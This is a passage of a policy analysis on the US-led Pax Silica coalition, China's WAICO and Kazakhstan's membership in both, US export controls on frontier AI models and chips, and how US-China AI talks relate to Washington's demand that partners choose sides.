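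Kazakhstan's two main Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, use weights that the American company Meta published, so the country does not simply take hardware from one side and models from the other. Chinese cooperation is more visible in research and training. On 18 August, four days after Reuters reported the draft letter, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to develop an AI platform for analysing scientific literature and planning experiments. Eurasianet also lists a joint project to build AI models for managing water, and a Chinese course that taught Kazakh space engineers to analyse satellite data for disaster warnings.

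Eurasianet reads this as pushback against Washington, but the evidence for Kazakhstan is thin. The academies had probably prepared their agreement before the leak, so the agreement mainly shows that nobody cancelled it. As of 26 August, Kazakh officials had not commented publicly on membership of both groups. They had little reason to answer a letter they had not received, and commenting would have disappointed one of two powerful partners.

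Washington has not publicly treated Kazakhstan as a problem. On 17 September the US consul general in Almaty, Peter Kaufman, told reporters that the relationship "has never been stronger", and included AI among the fields with the greatest commercial success. *‘Our Relationship With Kazakhstan Has Never Been Stronger,’ US Consul General Says* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that Kaufman put agreements between American and Kazakh companies at $17 billion over the past year. Trump has also invited Tokayev to the G20 summit in Miami in December, although Kazakhstan is not a G20 member. Both Kaufman's remark and the invitation are evidence against a plan to expel Kazakhstan from Pax Silica, though the remark is weaker evidence because a consul general is unlikely to criticise the host country.

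On 22 October RUSI still counted Kazakhstan among the 25 signatories of the Declaration, and as the only one in WAICO.

### The two texts compared

The draft letter claims that competing initiatives have "expectations" that conflict with those of Pax Silica. This can be checked against the documents. The table compares the Declaration with summaries of the WAICO agreement by SESEC, RCC and the Kazakh government.

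| Subject | Pax Silica Declaration | WAICO agreement | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Treaty creating an organisation | None |
| Other memberships | No rule | Open to any state; no rule in the published summaries | None |
| Suppliers | Reduce dependence and find reliable partners | Match countries that need AI with suppliers | If a member comes to rely on Chinese suppliers |
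| Networks and data centres | Build trusted networks | Cooperate on technology and wider access to AI | If a Chinese company builds or runs them |
| Sensitive technology | Protect it from undue access or control | Joint research and training for civilian purposes | If protected knowledge enters a joint project |
| Standards | Support a trusted group of AI developers and vendors | Harmonise technical standards | If the standards favour Chinese systems |

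The network clause should be read with care because published versions of the Declaration differ. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* prints a text in which signatories seek networks and data centres "free from control" by countries or entities of concern. That sentence comes closest to forbidding Chinese infrastructure, though signatories only "seek" such networks. NE Global may have printed an earlier draft, since its text has "coercive" dependencies where the version Australia's government published after the first summit has "excessive" ones.

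No row of the table shows a legal conflict. The Declaration is not binding, and nothing in the published summaries of the WAICO agreement requires a member to do what the Declaration discourages. A government can train engineers in Shanghai while selling uranium to American power companies and keeping its data centres out of Chinese control.

Washington has one reasonable complaint about the difference in legal form. Kazakhstan made a political promise to the United States, but its commitment to China is in a treaty it signed. If WAICO later adopted binding rules that clashed with Pax Silica's aims, Kazakhstan would have a legal reason to follow WAICO and only a political one to follow Washington. The agreement as summarised contains no such rules, but WAICO's Council can make decisions, and outsiders cannot yet know what it will decide.

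The letter also objects to "duplicative" initiatives, and it is partly right. WAICO hardly deals with the physical supply chain, which is Pax Silica's main concern, but the Kazakh government also expects Pax Silica to bring joint research and training for engineers, and WAICO promises much the same. The AI Opportunity Statement also overlaps with WAICO, since the statement's signatories want to explore exporting AI technology together, while WAICO hopes to connect its members with suppliers, many of whom will be Chinese. This kind of overlap creates competition for customers but does not force a government to break its commitments to either side.

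### Where distrust is reasonable

The remaining problem is political distrust, which does not depend on what the texts require. WAICO's members include Russia, Iran and Cuba, all under American sanctions. Iran's ambassador signed the agreement two weeks after Madiyev did. Even if the agreement covers only civilian work, a US official could reasonably worry about Kazakh specialists who run American chips and also attend WAICO workshops with Russian or Iranian colleagues, because much of what makes AI useful to a company is also useful to an army.

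In January, months before WAICO existed, Helberg suggested a way to handle this. Asked at the Hudson Institute about countries such as Kazakhstan that have close relations with China, he distinguished minerals from semiconductor manufacturing, said that "different issues raise different levels of sensitivity", and recommended strict standards and a policy of "trust but verify". Applied project by project, this approach would cause no difficulty for Kazakh uranium but considerable difficulty for the Ekibastuz data centre.

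Washington would have reason to ask who can enter the building at Ekibastuz, who maintains the network and who rents the computing power. It cannot learn any of this from WAICO membership. Kazakhstan has passed laws on controlled goods in recent years and tracks their movement electronically, which The Times of Central Asia considers relevant to whether the country could protect sensitive projects. Kazakhstan therefore has the tools, but American officials would still need evidence that it uses them against Chinese partners when necessary.

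The standards problem is harder to solve project by project. If WAICO's working groups wrote rules that suited Chinese systems and Kazakhstan adopted them nationally, American suppliers could lose business across the country even if no secrets leaked. Kazakhstan could avoid this by accepting only standards that both American and Chinese products can meet. It could also use its Council seat to argue for such standards, which would help American companies more than leaving the seat empty.

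### Other signatories since August

Kazakhstan remains the only signatory of the AI Opportunity Statement known to have joined WAICO. The eight countries that signed at the end of July did so before the letter leaked, and none is in Pax Silica. WAICO reportedly had 38 members by 19 August, one more than SESEC lists. If RUSI's October count was right, the extra member was not a Pax Silica country. No Statement signatory is known to have publicly rejected WAICO since August.

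Most governments close to Washington had already stayed out of WAICO in July, when there was no public warning to deter them, so the letter does not explain their absence. Several members of BRICS, including Brazil, Russia, South Africa and Indonesia, were among WAICO's founders. India and the UAE also belong to BRICS, but both had joined Pax Silica earlier in the year, and neither signed in Shanghai. India is a rival of China and the UAE wants American chips, so both had reasons to stay out before anyone told them to choose.

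## Whether US controls on models and chips weaken the coalition

US controls have done little visible damage to Pax Silica's membership. Nine parties joined on 25 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still switched off worldwide, and no government has publicly left since. The controls have done more damage to the State Department's offer, because there is no public sign that membership ever brought a government better access to frontier models. On chips, Washington eased its rules for one member in July and tightened them for another in November.

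### The charge and the reply

Critics charge that Washington asks partners to rely only on American AI while showing that it can cut off access overnight. French President Emmanuel Macron made a commercial version of this argument at the G7 summit in Evian, five days after the June directive. He said that sharing Mythos more widely was in Washington's own interest because nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, as Stargardter reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026).

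The word "alone" goes too far. The Pax Silica Declaration and the AI Opportunity Statement don't require anyone to use only American models, and the draft letter objects to joining rival initiatives, not to using other countries' software. But most of the best closed models are American, and a government that also avoids Chinese AI has few other sources of comparable models. A partner that follows the State Department's advice closely is therefore more vulnerable to decisions by the Commerce Department.

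Defenders of the controls answer that access to American models gives countries a reason to join a coalition only if outsiders don't get the same terms. They also argue that officials can exempt governments they trust, so a control aimed at Chinese intelligence officers need not hurt Japan. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* predicts such a system, with broad access to ordinary models and selective access to the best, on terms that vary by partner.

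The same article says that American leverage will last only if the gap in capability stays large and allies find the terms credible enough to stay. Kimi K3 has already put the gap in doubt. Credibility depends on whether officials exempt trusted partners in practice. Restrictions reward good partners only if those partners keep their access, and a country gains little by signing if it loses access on the same evening as one that has signed nothing.

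### Who got Mythos, and when

Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the directive ended the offer within days, as Chatham House recounts. The EU did not yet have access to the model. Before the directive, a source at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, told Agence Europe that access had "not yet been confirmed", and the two sides were still discussing how to keep the model secure.

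Anthropic had already given Mythos to selected users in more than 15 countries, including healthcare bodies and suppliers of power and water, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. It is unclear how many of them had switched to Mythos 5 when the directive arrived, three days after that model's release.

On 26 June Commerce let the first trusted organisations, all of them American, use Mythos 5 again, while the State Department was welcoming new partners at the Pax Silica summit. Chile's ambassador signed the Declaration that day, the second of the summit, according to *Conscious Dependence* (Amigo, 2026), an analysis for the Chilean think tank AthenaLab.

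Officials could reasonably say that they left most foreign companies off the list because they were two weeks into an emergency and knew American companies best. That explanation is weaker for Britain's AI Security Institute, which was one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos. Adding a few such institutions would have had little downside and would have shown allies that the exemption could cover them.

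When Commerce lifted the directive on 30 June, Fable 5 became available again to both members and non-members. Mythos 5 was at first available only to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, while Anthropic worked with the government on extending access to international partners. The European Commission, which had just signed the Declaration, was still seeking access. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 1 July that the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its discussions with Anthropic and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

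ENISA finally received Mythos 5 in September. The Commission confirmed this on 10 September, as Newman reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026). The agency may use the model only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. According to an insider cited by Techzine, Britain's institute had not received 5.1 at that point either, although Britain is a founding member of Pax Silica.

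The directive accounts for only 18 days of ENISA's delay, which lasted more than three months. The two sides also spent months arguing over what the access should include, and Washington's continuing influence over who could use Mythos 5 may have slowed them further. By contrast, OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Two American companies treated the same Pax Silica member very differently, which suggests that company policy mattered as well as US government policy.

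European law may also have helped bring about the agreement with Anthropic. On 2 August the EU gained the power to enforce its AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, and the Commission said it would seek access to models if necessary. It has not said whether this pressure led to the agreement. No published account credits Pax Silica, and the negotiations began in late May, a month before the Commission joined Pax Silica.

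The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, notes that the cause of the shutdown is hotly debated, and that some blame Anthropic for sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission. This is a rumour, and Lutnick's letter and Anthropic's account both give other reasons. If the rumour is true, officials saw a company from South Korea, a founding member of Pax Silica, as a security risk.

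Membership in Pax Silica may still have helped in ways that outsiders cannot see. The August framework for reviewing new models came with a list of "trusted partners" who get the models early, but Fortune (2026) reported that the names on it were unknown. Neither Japan nor Australia has said that Pax Silica earned it a place on the list.

### What became of the G7 scheme

At the opening dinner in Evian on 15 June, delegates from several countries asked American officials, mainly Lutnick, about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. These could be countries or companies, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), which relied on three diplomatic sources. An agreement would have let G7 countries use the models to strengthen their cyber defences.

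The White House made no promise, and an official said only that Trump's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and was committed to dealing with the security concerns about Anthropic's model, according to Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*. Macron expected progress within weeks. In their joint statement on 17 June, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

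Nobody is known to have agreed to the trusted-partners formula, although Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes it as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure. The scheme lost its immediate purpose when Commerce lifted the directive two weeks later, and no government has announced such a scheme since. The idea probably lapsed then. It may survive in the unpublished August framework, but in mid-October Conner still listed sharing with foreign governments among the framework's open questions.

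A G7 scheme would also have matched Pax Silica's membership poorly. In mid-June only two of the other six G7 countries, Japan and the United Kingdom, had signed the Declaration. The scheme would have included Canada, which has still not joined, and might have left out Australia, Israel and Singapore. Chatham House warned that a scheme limited to certain countries would increase fears of a gap between countries with the best models and those without them. Pax Silica's mineral suppliers would probably have been among the countries without them.

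### Easier chip rules for the UAE

The evidence on chips gives more support to defenders of the controls. On 10 July the Commerce Department gave the United Arab Emirates, which joined Pax Silica in January, much more favorable treatment under its export rules.

BIS sorts countries into groups that help determine what they can receive without an individual licence. It moved the UAE from two groups restricted over missile technology and over chemical and biological weapons to a favoured group, A:5. It also let the UAE government and certain companies receive advanced AI chips and servers without a licence.

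The change was narrower than it sounds. Chips sent to anyone else in the UAE still need a licence, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains. The approved buyers are:

- government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies
- subsidiaries of certain large American cloud companies
- two Emirati AI companies, whose approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless they "become US companies" or BIS decides otherwise

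The rule does not specify how an Emirati company would become American. The company might have to move its headquarters or sell a controlling stake, and the difference would probably matter to a government that hopes to build its own AI industry.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the upgrade to the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support for US security interests, its promise to prevent the misuse of American technology, and an AI cooperation framework the two governments signed in May 2025. The announcement does not mention Pax Silica, which began seven months after that framework.

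Washington can therefore give a trusted partner better terms, as it did with the UAE, but the UAE seems to have earned them through a bilateral relationship. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, are not sure what the United States received in return. BIS cites an Emirati commitment to match investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure, but it says the UAE had "reaffirmed" this commitment, so the promise was not new.

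### The November rule

Four months later, BIS made it harder to send advanced chips to another member, Singapore, which had helped found Pax Silica. The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence for exports of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. BIS describes them as countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there may end up with someone Washington does not want to have them.

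The rule's main target is China, where companies that cannot buy the best American chips can rent them by connecting to a data centre in another country. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that operators must add up the computing across data centres linked to work as one, so they cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's computing between several buildings.

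Data centres that already served such customers had 90 days to obtain a licence. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and further licence requirements (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

The security case for including Singapore is reasonable. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of passing on Nvidia chips. If Commerce overlooked this because Singapore had signed a declaration, Pax Silica membership would give cover to smugglers. Members that have given up sales to China would also have grounds to complain if another member became a route around the controls.

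The rule requires a licence rather than banning sales, so a careful Singaporean company may still get its chips. But it will have to wait, and delays can be damaging, as Kazakhstan found with its first supercomputer. American competitors in Singapore can avoid the wait because the rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the supplier files regular reports.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The announcement does not mention the State Department, although the National Security Council coordinates policy across departments and may have consulted it. The timing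 was awkward either way, because BIS dated its announcement 15 November, the day Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, which promises to protect sensitive technology.

The new rule formally scrapped most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that industry and American allies had protested. It also abolished the export category for model weights that the Biden rule had created. This removed an old grievance, but allies gained little in practice because the Biden rule was already no longer enforced.

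### Four countries compared

If US controls rewarded coalition membership, Singapore and the UAE should have fared better under them than Indonesia, which joined WAICO instead. Germany's case shows what a new member gained, because it signed the Pax Silica Declaration only in the last week of June.

| Country | Pax Silica | WAICO | Access to frontier models | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
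| Singapore | Founder, December 2025 | No | Lost Fable 5 on 12 June; regained it on 1 July | Licence required from 19 November, except for US-headquartered companies |
| UAE | Since January 2026 | No | Same as Singapore | Licence-free from 10 July for the government and approved companies |
| Germany | Since June 2026 | No | Same as Singapore; the EU's cybersecurity agency received Mythos 5 in September | No new country-wide requirement in November |
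| Indonesia | No | Founder, July 2026 | Same as Singapore | Same as Singapore |

Membership made no visible difference to access to models. Indonesia and Singapore lost Fable 5 on the same day and regained it on the same day. Germany benefits indirectly from ENISA's access, but the EU negotiated that access itself.

On chips, the US has treated two Pax Silica members in opposite ways, and a Pax Silica founder the same as a WAICO founder. The November rule's stated reason, the risk that chips will be diverted, fits its list of five countries better than punishment for joining WAICO does. Three of the five (Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil) helped found WAICO, but Singapore and Thailand are not members, and most of WAICO's founders are not on the list.

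In the three main decisions, being American helped a company more reliably than being from a Pax Silica country, though four countries are too few to establish a general rule. In June Commerce restored American organisations' access to Mythos 5 first. In July it approved American cloud companies in the UAE and gave two Emirati companies nine months to become American. In November it exempted companies headquartered in the United States from the new licence requirement.

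This is understandable for security reasons, because Washington can inspect an American company, order it to stop serving a customer and prosecute it if it refuses. But it makes the original problem worse for partners, because a government that relies on American-owned data centres depends on companies that Washington can direct, as it directed Anthropic in June. The obvious precaution is to download an open-weight model and run it on local servers, but a Singaporean company that wants to do this with new American chips now needs a licence for them.

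### Whether partners turned elsewhere

Commentators soon predicted that allies would turn away from American AI. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that countries may avoid the American AI stack because the United States can withhold it, and would then probably choose Chinese products. An article in War on the Rocks warns that, with Chinese models now cheaper and nearly as good, every unpredictable pause risks pushing developers, companies and governments towards a rival. Both forecasts are plausible, but neither piece names a country that has switched.

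There is somewhat more evidence of what governments say they intend. A.J. Bhadelia, who runs government affairs at the AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments were deciding to join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". This account fits the rest of the evidence well, but Cohere sells AI models and benefits when governments want an alternative to the large American AI companies.

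The EU has made the most substantial plans. The Commission has proposed large AI computing centres, which it calls "gigafactories", and laws to support European cloud, chip and AI companies and reduce reliance on American ones. It had already announced these plans when the G7 leaders met on 17 June, five days after the directive. Five days is too short to draft an industrial policy, so the shutdown cannot have caused the plans, but it may help them win votes and money. Critics say that Europe remains years behind.

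The EU's practical work since June has mostly aimed at getting more American AI. ENISA and the Commission are drawing up a blueprint for access to advanced models and building a secure platform to test them, due by the end of 2026. The attempt to arrange exemptions at the G7 had the same purpose. European governments spent the summer asking for the most restricted American model, so they probably have not decided that American models are too unreliable to use.

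Chile joined the coalition while the models were still switched off. The directive came two weeks before the Chilean ambassador signed, although Amigo presents the shutdown as a lesson that Chile learned just after joining. The government had therefore seen what Washington could do and joined anyway. That doesn't show it was untroubled by the shutdown, since Chile exports copper and lithium, signing required very little of it, and officials had probably decided to join before 12 June.

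Amigo recommends that Chile test Chinese open-weight models against strict technical standards rather than exclude them automatically. Amigo's example is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 30 June, the day Commerce lifted the directive. The recommendation comes from a think tank, and the Chilean government is not known to have adopted it.

No published account identifies a government or company that moved to an open-weight or domestic model because of the June shutdown. Some may have done so quietly, since companies rarely announce such decisions. But eighteen days is less time than most ministries need to choose a supplier, and customers could also switch to another American model because the directive applied only to Anthropic. A contract, budget or new purchasing rule that cited the shutdown would be good evidence of a lasting change. Growth in the use of Chinese models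 would be weaker evidence, because customers have other reasons to choose them, including low prices.

### Terms that partners could rely on

Pax Silica contains no commitment to stable access, and Amigo proposes adding one. Members would receive advance notice of suspensions like the one in June, and the coalition would adopt clauses to protect continuity of service. Chile would also seek its own agreement with the United States that includes deadlines and a way to complain if Washington broke it.

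Advance notice is the hardest of these to promise. Officials who think attackers are about to misuse a model will not wait while two dozen governments make other arrangements, and one of those governments might leak the warning. Washington could more easily promise exemptions from a suspension. Commerce could list partners' cybersecurity agencies, hospitals and power companies before the next emergency and exempt them on the first day of the suspension. The G7 discussed a similar scheme.

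Partners also need to know what would trigger another suspension. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two possible tests. Under the first, officials would restrict a model only if it let an adversary do substantially more than other available models already allow, so restrictions would be fairly rare. Under the second, they would restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, even if competing models had it too, and almost every frontier model might qualify.

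There is a serious argument for the stricter test, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, and proof that it is new may come too late. The narrower test would let allies keep a model when their enemies could use an equivalent one. Anthropic made essentially this argument for the narrower test in June. Commerce has not said which test it applies, so a foreign hospital considering an American model for its systems cannot easily judge the risk of losing access.

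Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, made a more modest request. He told Axios, in a remark published on 2 July, that trusted partners should take part in the process so that they applied similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". BIS eased the chip rules for the UAE on 10 July, but Washington has not announced a role for any partner in its decisions about models.

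## Whether talks with Beijing undercut the demand that partners choose

Washington could hold AI talks with Beijing and still ask its partners to stay out of WAICO without contradicting itself, because talking to a rival is different from joining an organisation the rival leads. The comparison is still awkward for the State Department, because the United States can get China's attention by itself, which most of its partners cannot do, and has reportedly delayed some of its own measures against Chinese companies to keep relations calm. It is less clear whether the pressure and the talks were part of one strategy. The public evidence suggests that the departments mostly acted separately over the summer, with more coordination on chips by November.

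### The charge of inconsistency

The argument has three premises:

1. State Department officials regard joining a Chinese-led AI initiative as incompatible with being a trusted American partner.
2. While they were preparing to tell partners this, the Treasury was arranging an AI dialogue with China.
3. Joining the initiative and holding the dialogue do not differ in any way that affects trust.

If all three are true, Washington was claiming a freedom that it denied its partners.

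The first premise describes the draft letter accurately, although the State Department had still not sent it in November. The second is well documented. The argument depends on the third, which usually goes unstated.

Few critics have explicitly argued that the talks undercut the demand. *Nathan Goes to China #3*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to a podcast episode, lists both the Bessent-led talks and the demand that about 35 countries pick a bloc, which it labels "the bullying-allies risk". It also mentions an older "hypocrisy pair", the American campaign to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of 5G networks and the US wiretap of the German chancellor Angela Merkel. But it doesn't argue that the talks and the demand contradict each other.

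China Daily's *Washington should stop creating division by coercing other nations to take sides* (2026), an editorial published two days after the leak, accused the United States of "weaponizing technological competition" and of forcing other countries into an either-or choice. Although Chinese state media had an obvious motive to charge Washington with inconsistency, the editorial did not mention that the United States was about to hold its own AI talks with Beijing. This was probably because Beijing wanted the talks and had nothing to gain by making them look like a lapse by Washington.

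### Talking to a rival and joining its organisation

Governments often talk to rivals about shared dangers without moving closer to them politically. Rivals need a way to explain accidents because they don't trust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a crisis hotline in 1963, and this did not make it acceptable for a NATO member to join the Warsaw Pact.

Bessent came close to making this argument in his November speech. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to a report carried by ChinaTechNews.com. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* also quotes his warning that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide". Trump was also cautious when he agreed to the incident channel in September, saying he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

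China's account of the September agreement supports this reading. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) describes the dialogue as a way to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". Neither the dialogue nor the incident channel commits either country to the other's suppliers or technical standards. WAICO, by contrast, was founded partly to match its members with suppliers and to harmonise their standards. Joining WAICO could therefore draw a country into China's AI industry in a way that the dialogue could not, so the third premise is false.

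That difference is smaller in practice than the hotline example suggests. The Warsaw Pact bound its members to defend one another, while WAICO has so far asked its members for very little. The State Department mostly objects to what membership might lead to.

Talks with China are not automatically safer than membership of a Chinese-led body, and in one respect the American talks could be more sensitive. Bessent expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. American specialists who explained how they look for dangerous abilities would probably reveal more about frontier models than a Kazakh engineer on a training course in Shanghai. Neither government has announced such an exchange, and it might well be worth the risk.

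The draft also leaves partners free to hold their own talks with Beijing, as Washington did. Its objection is to membership in competing initiatives, and nothing in the published passages rules out a bilateral dialogue. Kazakhstan could ask Beijing for its own incident channel without breaching the letter's terms. The charge that Washington's talks undercut its demand therefore fails as stated.

A fairer complaint is that permission to hold bilateral talks is much less useful to a small country. Xi flew to Washington with AI on the agenda, and Panama or Greece cannot expect such a visit. Small countries often deal with great powers through organisations in which they have a seat, and China is offering them a seat in WAICO. A rule that allows bilateral talks but forbids membership would deprive them of one of their few regular ways of being heard in Beijing, while the United States would lose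 nothing. The State Department could reply that these countries can already meet China at the UN. That is a reasonable answer on AI safety but a weak one on standards, because WAICO members may get a say in rules that their own suppliers will have to follow.

The way American officials spoke also invited the charge. An anonymous official told Reuters that partners "can't have it both ways", while the US government was itself planning to both compete and cooperate with China. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, concluded that Washington now saw neutrality as "a form of defection". If that were the rule, the Treasury's talks would be hard to defend. If the department objected only to partners joining a body that competes with its own, it could have added that they were free to discuss AI safety with China, as the United States was doing.

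The charge would become much stronger if Washington gave WAICO a role in the talks. If the United States sent an observer to WAICO, or agreed to share incident reports through it, American diplomats would find it hard to tell Kazakhstan to leave. The Asia Society's analysts, writing before WAICO's founding, expected Beijing's preference for Chinese-led and UN bodies to shape any bilateral dialogue. There is no public sign that Washington has given WAICO a role. The eight outcomes do not mention it, so Chinese negotiators either did not ask for recognition or did not get it.

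### Whether the pressure gave Washington leverage

Pressure on partners could have helped Bessent. If Chinese officials believed that Washington could keep minerals and customers from their AI industry, they might have offered something in the talks to prevent it. But the threat would have had to be credible, and the Americans willing to trade it away. The threat was weak because it was in an unsent draft letter and only one country was known to belong to both groups. No American official has said publicly that the letter was negotiable.

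The pressure could also have given Beijing a reason to postpone the talks or refuse the incident channel. Chinese officials' statements before and after the leak give some indication of whether it did.

China's public statements had been positive in July. On 24 July, eight days after the WAICO signing, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said China was willing to work with the United States to carry out what the two presidents had agreed on AI, as Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026) reported.

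Lin was much less friendly about the letter. On 19 August, less than four weeks after endorsing the dialogue, he said that China firmly opposed "taking sides and camp-based confrontation" on AI and that every country had the right to choose its partners, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). A longer Chinese version of his remarks, by 王 and 申 (2026), in *外交部：中方坚决反对在人工智能问题上搞选边站队、阵营对抗*, adds that AI is the shared achievement of all humanity. Neither report mentions the planned talks or a threat to cancel them.

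Chinese experts also criticised the letter in an article that 王 and 申 reprint. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry's academy, called the demand irrational, arguing that no country, including China or the United States, could balance AI development and safety alone. That argument supports talks with Washington as well as opposition to blocs. Hu Qimu, of a Chinese forum on the digital economy, predicted that a divided market would push China to build an AI industry less dependent on Western technology, at the expense of American companies. If Hu is right, any influence Washington gains through pressure would later shrink.

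A month after Lin's criticism, China sent Vice-Premier He Lifeng to New York, and it accepted the incident channel within a week of Bessent's proposal. The leaked letter therefore did not prevent an agreement, but this doesn't show that the letter helped to produce one. The presidents had agreed to a dialogue in May, and China had repeated its support in July. Both countries also benefit from being able to explain an AI accident quickly, so Beijing had good reason to accept the channel whatever Washington said to Kazakhstan.

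China was also unlikely to risk Xi's state visit over a draft that Washington had not sent, because it had more important things to protect. The September outcomes included an arrangement for reciprocal tariff cuts covering $30 billion and an extension of earlier trade agreements. Xinhua listed AI seventh among the eight outcomes.

Outside analysts also explained the result without reference to the letter. Just before the visit, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected little agreement on the subject. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping deal to slow AI was unlikely but that the two leaders might cooperate on its most dangerous risks. Campbell's forecast, which was based on shared danger, was more accurate. After the visit, analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) also described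 a shared risk alongside continuing competition.

It is harder to rule out that Beijing held back in the talks. China sent trade officials in September, and the November meeting produced a political understanding but no announced exchange between specialists. Resentment over the letter could have contributed, but no Chinese official has said so. A simpler explanation is that both governments had assigned the talks to their trade negotiators.

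Washington combined pressure and talks again in November, when the United States and some of its Pax Silica partners signed the San Francisco Declaration four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026), a South Korean report, interpreted the signing as a joint effort by Washington and its allies to limit China's influence over the AI supply chain. The presidents still met, and the meeting was friendly. Beijing seems willing to tolerate this much pressure for the sake of the wider relationship, but a letter that made governments leave WAICO would test that tolerance more seriously.

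### Whether export controls were on the table

Chinese officials brought up export controls in Geneva in 2024 and had good reason to do so again in New York, but it is not publicly known whether they did. According to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit*, the trade truce topped the agenda, and Washington was pressing Beijing over its supply of rare-earth magnets and other critical minerals. Bessent left chip controls out of his proposal for an incident channel, and export controls are not among the eight outcomes.

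The absence of export controls from the published outcomes is evidence that the governments announced no bargain over them, but it is weak evidence of what the two sides discussed. Lists of outcomes include only what the governments agreed and chose to publish. The negotiators may have argued about chips and settled nothing, or they may have treated the controls as a trade matter, since Bessent and He were responsible for both subjects.

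Such a bargain would have been a much clearer double standard towards partners than holding a dialogue. Pax Silica is meant to push its members towards joint projects and export controls, according to the Reuters report that TechCentral carried. A government that stops its companies from selling to China accepts the loss partly because it expects the United States to accept one too. If Bessent had relaxed American chip controls in return for Chinese promises on AI safety, Japanese and South Korean companies could have been forgoing sales to China while their American competitors regained theirs.

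There is no sign that this happened. The November chip rule instead tightened the restrictions on China and added to the burden on Singapore. Easing the controls would mainly have disadvantaged partners that enforce similar restrictions of their own, while tightening them affected partners whose companies import American chips or run data centres for foreign customers. The more pressing matter for Kazakhstan was whether Washington would license the chips for Kazakh data centres.

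Washington's reported delay in blacklisting DeepSeek and other Chinese companies came closest to a double standard. The United States was weighing its security concerns against good relations with China, much as Kazakhstan does, although sparing a company is different from joining its government's organisation. A partner could reasonably ask why only Washington should be allowed to make that compromise.

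### One policy or several

The administration may have planned to strengthen its coalition and protect its technology while talking to Beijing about accidents. Or the State, Commerce and Treasury departments may each have pursued their own aims, with results that look like a strategy only in hindsight. The order of events fits both explanations, so what officials said and who took part in each decision are better evidence.

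Bessent's remarks are the best evidence that the talks and the demand that partners choose were part of a single policy. In May, Lawder reported, he credited the American lead with bringing Beijing to the talks. On 23 June, while the talks were still being planned, he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. He evidently saw no conflict between competing with China and talking to it, and he made the same case at greater length in his November speech. But his published remarks do not connect the talks with the demand that partners choose.

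Leading Republicans in Congress were openly hostile to China. On 25 June, the day the Pax Silica summit opened, Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America "the superhero" of the AI contest and China the "supervillain", according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), a news article on Senator Jim Banks' website. Such hostility suggests political support for a hard line, but it doesn't show that Congress or the White House had planned how the coalition and the talks would fit together.

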